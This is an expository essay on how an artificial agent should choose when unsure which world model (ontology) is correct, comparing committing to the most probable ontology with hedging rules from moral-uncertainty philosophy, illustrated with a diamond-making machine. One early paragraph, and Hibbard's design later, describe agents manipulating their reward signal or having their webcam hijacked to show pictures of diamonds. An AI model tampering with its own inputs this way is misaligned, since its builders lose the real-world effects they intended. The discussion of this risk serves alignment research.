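# Committing to the Most Probable Ontology or Hedging Across Several

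## Uncertainty about which ontology is correct

In research on artificial agents, an ontology is the set of entities, states and laws that an agent uses to model the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and legal moves. A household robot's might contain rooms, furniture and people, and a physicist's contains particles and fields. An agent plans by predicting the consequences of each available action, and it can only predict consequences that it can describe in terms of its ontology.

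Often more than one ontology fits the evidence. The agent then has some credence in each (the probability it gives to that ontology being correct), and it may have to act before it learns which is right. It can commit, which means choosing the act that is best according to the most probable ontology. Or it can hedge, which means letting more than one ontology influence the choice by averaging, voting, bargaining or guarding against the worst case. This would be a fairly routine problem in decision theory, except that the agent's goal often means different things in different ontologies.

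Claims about an agent's ontology need some justification, since an observer can read a world model into almost any behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. It also cites a stronger kind of result, Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Some recent systems make the ontology explicit. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, that starts out knowing which actions it can take but not what they do. One part of its model lists objects, types, properties and relations, with a measure of uncertainty about the objects, and a separate part encodes how things change.

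### Goals that depend on a world model

The writer Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model treats everyday objects such as coins as basic, with no smaller parts, and describes their motion with something like high-school physics. The robot's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number according to how good it is. This function takes as input a list of everyday objects with their shapes and colours. A prankster then replaces the world model with one based on modern particle physics, which is far more accurate but has no entry for a coin. The utility function gets the wrong type of input and produces an error, which crashes the robot's control program even though the coins are still there.

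In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is not well defined in the new world model it has accepted. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may contain no reference to them at all. A goal can also lack a counterpart in the agent's model in more ordinary cases. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the agent learns its model from experience, nothing guarantees that any variable in the model will correspond to John Smith or his health.

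One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects, which the agent may learn to manipulate. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with the example of an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds. Such an agent can arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it those pictures.

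The other course is to re-express the original utility function over the states of the new ontology. De Blanc proposed one way to compute this translated utility, using a probabilistic map between the old and new states. But part of the translation requires judgement. Suppose that programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and their machine later discovers neutrons. Arbital discusses whether carbon-14 should count, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bonds. The old definition does not settle this, because the programmers wrote it for a model without neutrons.

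### State uncertainty and model uncertainty

De Blanc's worked example is a corridor of four cells. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. When it sees neither end, it does not know which of the two middle cells it occupies, so it is uncertain about the state of the world within one model. If it were also unsure whether the corridor has four cells or five, it would be uncertain about which model is right.

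Expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about the state of the world. An agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest total. This requires one utility function that covers every outcome. Arbital describes an imaginary diamond maker that considers an enormous range of possible universes and adds up the amount of diamond in each, weighted by the universe's probability. All of these universes consist of classical atoms, so they share one ontology, and the same rule for counting diamond applies to each.

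An agent considering several ontologies needs a utility function for each before it can compare anything. De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies, perhaps members of one parametric family (models that differ only in the values of some parameters), with translations to all of them in place before anyone switched the agent on. In his paper, however, he analysed only an old ontology and a new one, and assumed that the agent already believed the new one to be more accurate. This removes the decision problem. An agent that has fully adopted the new ontology needs only a translation, whereas one that gives it a credence of 0.6 also needs a policy for the other 0.4.

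De Blanc also suggested that one might drop the distinction by specifying a single model, assigning utilities to only some of its states and leaving the agent to generalise to the rest. This probably would not solve the problem, because the agent would still have to decide what a state without an assigned utility is worth, and several ways of extending the utility function might be credible.

Economists distinguish between risk, ambiguity, and misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines risk as uncertainty about outcomes given one fully specified probabilistic belief, ambiguity as uncertainty about which belief in a set is correct, and misspecification as the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. Choosing among ontologies is most like ambiguity, but a change of ontology can also change what the agent is counting, which is rare in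 economic problems. An investor who cannot tell which of two market models is right can still count the result in money under both. Formal work often assumes that the correct model is among the candidates, which seems optimistic for theories of matter. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) traces this assumption to the statistician Abraham Wald and regards it as often questionable.

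### Acting on an ontology without believing it

An agent can commit to an ontology in its choices without becoming certain that the ontology is true. If its credence in an ontology is 0.40, it can act exactly as it would if that ontology were true while still giving 0.60 to the rivals. Economists do something like this when they estimate a model from data and then work out the best decision as if the point estimates were true. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, criticise this practice because it ignores ambiguity about the model and leads to disappointment once the decision is made. Their criticism concerns the decision rule, which an economist can follow while knowing that the estimates are uncertain.

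An agent that rounded its credence in an ontology up from 0.40 to 1 would be making a different mistake, because it would be misjudging the evidence, and it could not easily correct this later. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a hypothesis with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever the agent later observes. An agent that acts on its favourite ontology but leaves its credence at 0.40 can change its policy as soon as another ontology becomes more probable. So the strong case against overconfidence is not yet a case against committing.

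### Rules from the study of moral uncertainty

The explicit rules for such choices come largely from philosophy, where the rivals are ethical theories. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than the facts of a case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who knows that her £20 would buy either a pleasant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She does not know whether she must give the money away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Among seventeenth-century theologians, Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making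 Under Uncertainty* dates sustained modern attention to Ted Lockhart's 2000 book. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, object that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on her credences in them. They accept that her beliefs about non-moral facts matter, so their objection has little force where the uncertainty is about physics, but it might have some where the uncertainty is about what should count as diamond.

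These rules use two terms. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an act, when that strength is measurable. For an ontology, the equivalent is translated utility. A disagreement point is what each party to a bargain receives if they reach no agreement. The rules are given below with ontologies in place of ethical theories.

- My Favourite Theory: choose the act that is best according to the ontology in which you have most credence.
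- My Favourite Option: choose the act that is most likely to be the best one, adding together the credences of all the ontologies that rank it first.
- Maximizing expected choiceworthiness: choose the act with the highest credence-weighted average of choiceworthiness.
- Maximin: choose the act whose worst result is least bad, ignoring the credences.
- Moral parliament: choose whatever would emerge if imagined delegates, numbered in proportion to credence, voted or bargained on behalf of their ontologies.
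- Nash bargaining, in its credence-weighted form: choose the act $x$, or the lottery over acts, that maximizes $\prod_i (u_i(x)-d_i)^{p_i}$, where $u_i(x)$ is the value of $x$ according to ontology $i$, $d_i$ is that ontology's disagreement point and $p_i$ is its credence.

Following My Favourite Theory means committing to the most probable ontology, while the other rules are ways of hedging. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argued for committing partly because it needs no comparison of value between theories, though Gustafsson withdrew his support in 2022. MacAskill and his co-authors defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the default and mention maximin as a rule one might adopt when one has no idea what credences to assign. Bostrom (2009) sketched the parliament informally, and Newberry and Ord developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach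 to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), where they tentatively favour a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied the Nash formula to ethical theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), but they lean towards a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

### A diamond machine and three theories of matter

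These rules conflict even in a small example. A machine must make diamond and has four policies to choose from. Three rival theories of matter, A, B and C, remain credible. The table gives the tonnes of diamond that each policy would yield under each theory.

| Policy | A (credence 0.40) | B (credence 0.35) | C (credence 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Process b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
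| General process h | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Process g | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Theory A is the most probable of the three, but it is still more likely to be false than true. Processes a, b and g each depend on a mechanism that exists under only one theory, and yield nothing if that theory is wrong. Process h works equally well under all three.

The example is deliberately simplified. Exactly one of the three theories is true, and the machine knows the yields under each theory. It also already has a translation of "diamond" into each one. The machine must choose now, without first running an experiment or consulting its programmers. Arbital recommends consulting the programmers when several readings of a goal remain and they call for different strategies.

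Process h is not the best policy under any of the theories, so a machine that chooses it knows that some other process would have made more diamond. This need not be a defect. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues adapt from Frank Jackson, a doctor can give one of two drugs, each equally likely to cure the patient or kill him, or a third that is certain to cure him almost completely. She should surely give the third, although she knows it is not the best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the illustrative values are 100 for the full cure, −100 for death and 90 for the partial cure. The payoffs in the diamond table favour the safe option less strongly, so intuition helps less. Process h gives 60 per cent of what process a or b could achieve, and a wrong guess only leaves the hopper empty.

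The table also assumes that a tonne of diamond has the same value under every ontology. Treating the 40 tonnes under C as four times as valuable as the 10 under A is an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement that a difference in value on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. MacAskill and colleagues call theories unit-comparable when ratios between such differences are meaningful. Measuring both amounts in tonnes does not settle the comparison, because what counts as diamond under C is whatever the translation picks out there, and that may not deserve the same value per tonne as its counterpart under A. Someone who doubted the common scale could divide every entry in C's column by ten. The 40 would become a 4, but process g would still be the best policy under C, followed by h, with a and b tied at zero, and the ratios between differences within the column would stay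 the same. My Favourite Theory uses only A's column, so the change does not affect it, but any rule that adds numbers across the columns depends on how they are scaled relative to each other.

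## Acting on the most probable ontology

In the diamond example, a machine that follows My Favourite Theory runs process a, which has the highest yield under A, the most probable theory. There is a 0.60 probability that A is false, in which case the machine makes no diamond.

The choice also depends on A's narrow lead over B. If new evidence moved 0.03 of credence from A to B, B would lead by 0.38 to 0.37 and the machine would switch to process b, but it would not run the safe process, h, before or after the switch.

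### The rule and its history

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, described an agent whose most plausible ethical system mildly supports an act that a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely argued that the agent should act on the most plausible system, because ethical systems describe the moral world in such different terms that nobody can validly compare mild support under one with strong condemnation under another.

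Ted Lockhart named the rule "My Favourite Theory" in 2000. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) calls the name disparaging, but he thinks the rule captures what many people already do when they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live by the theory they picked. He defines an option as acceptable if and only if some theory permits it and the agent has no more credence in any other theory.

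Under this rule, the agent picks the ontology $k$ it considers most probable and chooses an act $x$ that maximizes the translated utility $u_k(x)$. If the outcome of $x$ is uncertain within $k$, then $u_k(x)$ is an expected utility, so the agent still weighs probabilities within that ontology.

The simple rule has two gaps, which MacAskill and colleagues regard as fixable. The first concerns ties. In their example, John is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. A machine evenly divided between A and B could likewise build the furnace for process a in the morning and scrap it in the afternoon to make room for process b. The second gap appears when the favourite theory rates two options equally. Suppose process a has two settings that both give 10 tonnes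 under A, and the second also gives 2 tonnes under B. The simple rule allows either setting, although the second is better under B and no worse under A.

Gustafsson and Torpman closed both gaps in 2014. In their version, an agent with several theories tied as most credible is not allowed to follow the one it has violated most recently. If the favourite theory does not settle the choice between two options, the agent turns to the next most credible theory, and so on. This version is less elegant, but it avoids the odd verdicts.

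### An agent design that commits

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, designed an agent that commits to its most probable ontology, though he was working on a different problem. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he tried to stop agents from tampering with their observations by computing utility from a model of the environment that the agent has learned, so he had to specify which model to use.

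The candidate models are programs. Each takes the agent's actions as input and generates observations, possibly with some randomness. Given a history $h$ of past actions and observations, the agent adopts the program

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q \in Q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

where $Q$ is the set of programs and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. The prior probability $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with an advantage. By Bayes's rule, the program with the highest product is also the most probable one given the history.

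Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the likelihood with a three-step history in which the agent observes 1, then 0, then 1. One candidate program ignores the agent's actions and always produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The probability that it produces this history is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program has two internal states and could have produced the same history along two paths, with probabilities of 0.024 and 0.2, for a total of 0.224. The two-state program therefore fits the history better, but each extra bit of length halves the prior. If it were one bit longer than the first program, its score would fall to 0.112, below the first program's 0.128, and the agent would adopt the simpler program.

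The agent then computes utility from the internal states of the winning program:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)$$

Here $z$ is one possible sequence of internal states, and $u_q(h,z)$ is the utility of the history if those were the true states. The sum is an ordinary expected utility. The agent averages over its uncertainty about the program's internal states and ignores every other program.

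A longer example shows how the agent attaches a goal to an ontology it has learned. The environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can observe two of them. The agent's designers reward it for matching one of its actions to whichever variable it cannot observe, without specifying what that variable is. The observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track the cycle, so the agent infers a third variable and attaches its goal to that.

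The goal would not have referred to anything definite if the most probable program had contained no hidden variable, or several. Hibbard accepts that in such cases the agent may fail, or may keep learning in case it finds a match. Committing to the most probable program could therefore leave the agent without a usable goal even though an only slightly less probable program contained the variable it needed. This drawback has no obvious parallel in ordinary decisions under risk.

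### Hibbard's reasons for using one model

The 2012 journal version of *Model-based Utility Functions* briefly gives a reason for preferring one program to a mixture. A single program with built-in randomness can model a random environment, while deterministic programs would require a probability distribution over many programs, which is arguably a more complex model. This explains why Hibbard allowed randomness inside his programs, but not why an agent unsure which random program is correct should ignore all but one.

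His book adds an argument about computability. A lookup table that lists the observations in order is a program that always fits the history. If the table is $n$ bits long, its score is $2^{-n}$, and no program longer than $n$ bits can beat it, so the agent has only finitely many candidates to check. A mixture of all the programs would follow Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits, but it is a sum of infinitely many terms, which no agent can compute exactly. Hibbard concedes that an agent could approximate this sum to any desired precision in finite time. His exhaustive search for the best program takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate in either case. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) keeps the same formula in a later design, in which the agent also models its own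 calculations of value. These points do not show that committing leads to better decisions.

The most probable program is also not necessarily the true one. A random process can produce a misleading history, and if the misleading part comes early and the environment never returns to those states, later observations may not correct the error. In the three-variable example, rare random changes might coincide with the agent's actions, and the agent would learn a connection that does not exist. Hibbard thinks this is very unlikely after a long training period. He also argues that, for a restricted class of programs, the most probable program and the true one will behave very similarly as the history grows.

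That result covers the observations that the two programs produce, but the agent's utility depends on what the programs contain. Hibbard notes that if two programs give every history the same probability, the agent always chooses the shorter one, even when the longer one is true. The two programs may contain different objects, so an agent with a goal about diamond could predict every observation correctly and still be wrong about how much diamond there is.

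### The argument for following one theory

Gustafsson and Torpman offered a positive case for committing, which one can set out in four premises.

1. An ethical theory ranks the available acts, and may measure the differences between them, but it typically does not specify how large those differences are in the units of another theory.
2. Having credence in two theories does not commit an agent to any exchange rate between them, so a rule that needs an exchange rate depends on an arbitrary choice.
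3. A rule should not lead an agent whose credences stay fixed through a series of choices that leaves it worse off according to every theory in which it has credence.
4. My Favourite Theory needs no exchange rate, and while credences stay fixed the agent follows a single theory throughout, so its choices are inconsistent only if that theory is.

An agent that accepts these premises has a reason to prefer My Favourite Theory both to averaging, which needs a common scale for comparing value across theories, and to rules that add up the credence behind each option, which can make the agent's choices cyclical.

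Gustafsson illustrates the missing exchange rate with two kinds of utilitarianism, one that values total well-being and one that values average well-being. Suppose an agent treats one unit of the average as equal to one unit of the total. An act that adds a million units of well-being to a population of billions will barely change the average, so the average view will have almost no influence on most choices. Some other rate would give the average view more influence, but he thinks any particular rate would be arbitrary.

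This argument is weaker for ontologies. The machine's three columns are all translations of one utility function, which its designers wrote to reward diamond, whereas average utilitarianism is not a translation of total utilitarianism. If two theories of matter differ only in whether they recognise neutrons, a tonne of ordinary diamond under one naturally corresponds to a tonne under the other. An ontology with no clearly defined atoms may offer no such match, and in that case the objection that exchange rates are arbitrary applies in full.

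The consistency premise carries over because it concerns only rankings and credences. But it requires the credences to stay fixed, which is demanding for an agent that is still learning. Gustafsson's later argument against the rule depends on what happens when they change.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose someone gives credence 0.51 to the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 0.49 to the view that it is much worse. She can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. Holding back is a minor wrong on the first view, while going ahead is a grave wrong on the second. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go ahead. MacAskill and colleagues, who use this case, consider that reckless, because holding back would slightly increase her chance of acting wrongly but greatly reduce how wrong her act might be.

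In Gustafsson's numerical version of the objection, one option is worth 5 on the more credible theory and 1 on the other, while the alternative is worth 4 on both. Choosing the first option therefore gains one unit if the more credible theory is true and loses three if it is false, and the credences are almost equal. Gustafsson replies that one cannot tell from these numbers under which theory more is at stake. If one divides the second theory's numbers by ten, as one could with C's column in the diamond table, the loss shrinks to 0.3 of a unit, which is smaller than the gain. Without an exchange rate between the theories, there is no fact about whether the loss exceeds the gain, and the objection depends on that comparison.

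The difficulty of comparing value across theories is a good reason to act on the most probable one when the theories have nothing in common, but ontologies often have to account for the same physical objects. Suppose a machine that makes diamond has a credence of 0.51 in theory A and 0.49 in theory B. Under A, process a would gain it 10 more tonnes of diamond. Under B, the process would destroy a warehouse holding 1,000 tonnes that the machine has already made. The lumps in the warehouse exist whichever theory is true, and the owners want to keep them, so it would be strange to insist that their loss under B has no comparable value under A. Running process a would be a bad decision, even if utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are hard to compare.

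### The act most likely to be wrong

An agent with many candidate theories may have little credence in any of them, including the most probable one. For example, it might have a credence of 0.2 in theory A, under which process a is the better choice, and 0.1 in each of eight rivals, under which process b is better. If the agent acts on the most probable theory, it will run process a, even though that choice has a 0.8 probability of being wrong.

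A high probability of choosing wrongly is not a decisive objection by itself, since the doctor in Jackson's case rightly gives a drug that she knows is not the best. The objection to process a must then be that a particular alternative is probably right. My Favourite Option reflects this idea by adding up the credence in favour of each act and picking the act with the most. MacAskill and colleagues report that Lockhart considered this rule and rejected it. Under this rule, the machine would run process b when there are eight rivals. In the original table it would run process a, as it would under My Favourite Theory, because no other process is more likely to be best.

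Gustafsson and Torpman objected that My Favourite Option can lead an agent to choose in a circle. Another table shows how, using the original credences and the yields, in tonnes, of three new processes.

| Process | A (credence 0.40) | B (credence 0.35) | C (credence 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| y | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| z | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose the machine has set up process x, and someone offers to replace it with z for a fee of 0.1 tonnes of diamond. A machine that follows My Favourite Option accepts, because z is better than x under B and C, which have a combined credence of 0.60. It then accepts an offer to replace z with y for the same fee, because y is better under A and B (combined credence 0.75). Finally, it accepts an offer to replace y with x for the same fee, because x is better under A and C (combined credence 0.65). The machine is back at process x with 0.3 tonnes less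 diamond under every theory. A machine that follows My Favourite Theory would refuse the first offer, because x is the best of the three processes under A.

An agent that saw all three offers coming might refuse the first. MacAskill and colleagues, whose own account can also produce preferences that go in a circle, argue that whether such preferences do any damage depends on whether an agent should foresee its later choices and plan the whole sequence. Gustafsson thinks very modest reasoning backwards from the last offer is enough to defeat such defences. The dispute is unresolved, but My Favourite Option shares another problem with My Favourite Theory. An agent that follows My Favourite Option ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so it can never choose process h, which is not the best option under any theory.

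### How finely to divide the candidates

My Favourite Theory also depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose physicists discover that theory A has two versions, which differ in a detail that doesn't affect any of the four processes. The machine divides its credence of 0.40 equally between them. Each version now has 0.20, so theory B, with 0.35, becomes the most probable, and the machine switches from process a to process b even though it has learned nothing about diamond. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case in ethics, in which Sophie gives 0.60 to utilitarianism and 0.40 to a rival theory, then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms.

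Gustafsson and Torpman responded that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that it will never face a situation in which they prescribe different acts. By this principle, the two versions of A count as one theory again if the machine is certain that the detail will never matter.

In MacAskill's counterexample, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller total distributed equally. Her credence is 0.02 in utilitarianism, which counts only the total, and 0.98 in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. She does not know how much extra weight is right, so she divides the 0.98 among 98 versions of prioritarianism, with 0.01 in each. All 98 favour the equal distribution, but Gustafsson and Torpman's principle treats them as separate theories because they disagree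 about some rare cases she might face later. Utilitarianism is therefore the theory she considers most probable, and the principle requires her to choose the unequal distribution even though she thinks utilitarianism is 98 per cent likely to be false.

Gustafsson answers by asking why this seems wrong. If the reason is that 0.98 of Tracy's credence favours the equal distribution, the critic is relying on My Favourite Option, which leads to cyclical choices. If the reason is that the 98 versions belong together, the critic has accepted a natural way to group theories, which a defender of My Favourite Theory can also use. A critic might claim only that a theory with a tiny credence should never determine the choice. Gustafsson compares this to requiring a supermajority in an election, which makes voting paradoxes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. He also suggests that a bias against theories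 with an adjustable element may be justified, since arbitrariness counts against a theory.

The suggestion about arbitrariness seems mistaken, at least for ontologies. An unexplained constant in a theory of matter may be a reason to give the whole family of versions less credence, but Tracy's 0.98 already includes any such reduction, so dividing it by 98 applies the penalty twice. The problem can be worse with physical constants, because many of them could take any value in a range. An agent that spreads its credence smoothly over the range gives every exact value a probability of zero, so it can never rank any version as the most probable ontology, however well the family fits the evidence.

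Hibbard's agent avoids probabilities of zero because its candidates are programs, each with a finite length and a positive prior. But it treats two programs that differ only in a constant as separate candidates. In the example with three variables, *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that the fraction 99/100 is shorter to write than other values very close to it, which gives the program containing it a higher prior. That helps the agent choose a value within a family of such programs. If a family's credence is divided among many long programs, however, the agent could still choose one short program with different objects, even if the family as a whole were far more probable. Gustafsson's proposal to group the versions is a better answer, but it needs an account of which ontologies belong together.

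### Following the most credible group

Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that the content of ethical theories, including the deeper claims that justify their judgements of value, determines how an agent should compare and combine them. Theories that share enough content are comparable, but others may not be. As Gustafsson reports it, under Tarsney's hybrid rule the agent hedges by combining theories into groups as far as their content allows, then commits to the most credible group.

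Two ontologies belong in the same group if the agent can translate its goal between them, which requires matching their states well enough to convert an amount of diamond in one into an amount of equal value in the other. The choice in the diamond example therefore depends on which theories can be matched this way.

| Comparable theories | Most credible group | Chosen process |
|---|---|---|
| None | A alone (0.40) | a |
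| A and B | A and B (0.75) | h |
| A and C | A and C (0.65) | g |
| B and C | B and C (0.60) | g |

If only A and B are comparable, process h averages 6 tonnes across them, while process a averages 5.3 and process b averages 4.7. The machine therefore runs the safe process, h, even though no theory ranks it first. If only B and C are comparable, the machine ignores A, its most probable theory, and runs process g, which yields nothing under either A or B. If all three are comparable, the hybrid is the same as maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

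MacAskill and colleagues object that the hybrid does not help Tracy if none of her theories are comparable with each other, because utilitarianism is then the most credible group with a credence of only 0.02. This objection is less worrying for ontologies, because versions of a physical theory that differ only in a constant contain the same objects, and translating a goal from one to another is almost trivial. The agent would group these versions and add their credences. Splitting theory A into two versions would therefore not change the machine's choice.

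A harder problem is that translation comes in degrees. The agent might lose only a little meaning when it translates its goal from A to B, and a little more from B to C, but lose too much from A to C. B would then belong with both A and C, which don't belong with each other, so the three can't be divided cleanly into groups. The agent would need a threshold for acceptable loss, and the table shows that a small change in that threshold could change which process it runs.

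One could also argue that there is only ever one group. Every translated utility function derives from the one the designers wrote, so all ontologies with a translation belong together, and the hybrid reduces to averaging over them. Only ontologies into which the goal does not translate would be left out. If one of those had more credence than all the others combined, then under the hybrid, the agent would follow an ontology in which it has no reason to prefer any act to another. The agent could use Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for indifference and turn to the next most credible group. It would then be acting on ontologies that it thinks are probably false, because those are the only ones in which it has a goal.

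## Committing while evidence is still arriving

Gustafsson and Torpman assumed fixed credences when they argued that My Favourite Theory leads to consistent choices over time. Gustafsson later argued that if credences change, an agent that follows the rule can end up with a plan that is worse than another available plan under every theory the agent considers possible.

### A plan that is worse under every theory

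Gustafsson imagines someone with a credence of 1/2 in each of two ethical theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4.

She will then have to choose between a gamble and a safe option. If the paper supports T1, the gamble is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. If it supports T2, the gamble is worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. The safe option is always worth 4 on both theories.

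Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the gamble whatever the paper says. If T1 is true, there is a probability of 1/2 + ε that the paper supports it, so the expected value of this plan on T1 is

$$(\tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon)\cdot 5 + (\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 = 3 + 4\varepsilon.$$

By symmetry, the expected value on T2 is the same. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on each theory, which is more than 3 + 4ε because ε is below 1/4. She can work this out before she opens the paper. Gustafsson concludes that an adequate rule should never lead an agent to follow a plan when another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory to which the agent gives some credence.

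This argument requires only comparing 3 + 4ε with 4 on T1, and then again on T2, so multiplying all of T2's values by a thousand would not affect it. The main defence of My Favourite Theory, that value cannot be compared across theories, therefore does not answer the argument.

The paper's conclusion determines which gamble she faces, which is a little odd. Gustafsson removes this dependence in a longer case, where a random event decides whether the gamble is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 or the reverse, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. My Favourite Theory then requires her to gamble only when the gamble is worth 7 on the theory she currently favours. That plan is worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is less than 6 if ε is below 1/3.

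### A test before the choice

A simpler version works for ontologies. Suppose a machine gives equal credence to two theories of matter and can choose from three processes with these yields in tonnes.

| Process | A (credence 0.50) | B (credence 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 5 |
| s | 4 | 4 |

Before choosing, the machine runs a test that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, whichever theory is true. If the result favours A, the machine's credence in A rises to 0.60, and under My Favourite Theory it runs process p. If the result favours B, it runs process q. Under either theory, the expected yield is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 tonnes, whereas process s would have given 4 tonnes.

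If the test is right with probability $t$, following the favourite yields $1 + 4t$ tonnes, which is more than 4 only when $t$ is above 0.75. My Favourite Theory doesn't use this threshold, so the machine acts on a 51 per cent test exactly as it would on a 99 per cent test. Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. The majority verdict is then right about 73 per cent of the time with nine runs and just over 75 per cent with eleven.

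The rule can also lead the machine to refuse better evidence. Suppose the first result favours A, and someone then offers a free second test that is right 90 per cent of the time. Under A, running process p immediately yields 5 tonnes. Taking the test first yields only 4.6 on average, because one time in ten the test is wrong and the machine runs process q. A machine that applies My Favourite Theory to the decision about testing therefore refuses the test. But before the first result arrives, the expected yield under each theory is 3.4 tonnes if the machine will refuse the second test and 4.6 if it will take it. A defender of the rule could exempt decisions about gathering evidence, but would then need a separate rule for them.

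Committing isn't always dominated in this way. In the original diamond example, suppose a test indicates the true theory half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Whichever theory it indicates becomes the most probable, so the machine acts on that theory. It makes an average of 5 tonnes under A, 5 under B and 20 under C. The safe process, h, makes 6 tonnes under all three, which is better under A and B but much worse under C. If g yielded 10 tonnes under C instead of 40, committing would average 5 tonnes under every theory, and h would be better whichever theory was true.

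### Deciding on a plan in advance

A defender of My Favourite Theory might reply that the agent should choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. In Gustafsson's case with the new paper, the best plan on T1 is to gamble if the paper supports T1 and play safe otherwise, while the best plan on T2 is the reverse. Neither theory permits gambling in both situations, so an agent that applies My Favourite Theory to whole plans avoids that bad plan.

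Gustafsson answers that an agent that keeps to its plan ignores the moral evidence it has since received, which doesn't seem conscientious. He also sees no reason why an earlier evaluation of the plan should have authority over a later one.

Ignoring evidence is an even worse fault in a machine that can run experiments. Suppose the machine with processes p, q and s considers theory A very slightly more probable than B when it makes its plan. The best plan under A is to run process p whatever the test shows, because a result in favour of B must be an error if A is true. This plan yields 5 tonnes under A and 1 under B, so process s no longer does better under both theories, but the test is useless. Resolving in advance also doesn't lead the machine to process s, because s isn't the best process under either theory.

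Gustafsson's point about a privileged moment seems weaker here, because a machine's designers often do fix its policy at a particular time, before they switch it on. But if they used the resolute version of the rule, the machine would never change its policy in response to evidence against their favourite ontology.

### Rules that rescale value

Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other rules that avoid exchange rates between theories. One is My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be right. With two theories, that is the option the more probable theory favours. He also considers rules that normalize value by rescaling each theory's numbers before averaging them. One such rule gives the best available option a value of 1 on each theory and the worst a value of 0. In a choice between a gamble and a safe option, the gamble gets 1 on the favourite theory and 0 on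 the other, and the safe option gets the reverse. The gamble then has the higher average, 1/2 + ε against 1/2 − ε. Equalizing the variance of values across theories has the same effect when there are only two options.

The machine's choice depends on which options are available. With processes p, q and s available, s has a normalized value of 0.75 under both theories. After a result in favour of A, p averages only 0.60, so the machine runs s. Equalizing the variance also favours s, because both theories assign the same three values, so their variances are already equal. But removing q, which the machine wasn't going to run, makes both kinds of normalization favour p. The Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats minus how many beat it, favours p even with all three available.

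One could avoid this by normalizing over a wider set of options, but Gustafsson objects that the set of all possible options may have no best or worst member. Normalizing over every plan available at the start would avoid the bad plan in his first case, but the agent's choice would then depend on options it could no longer reach.

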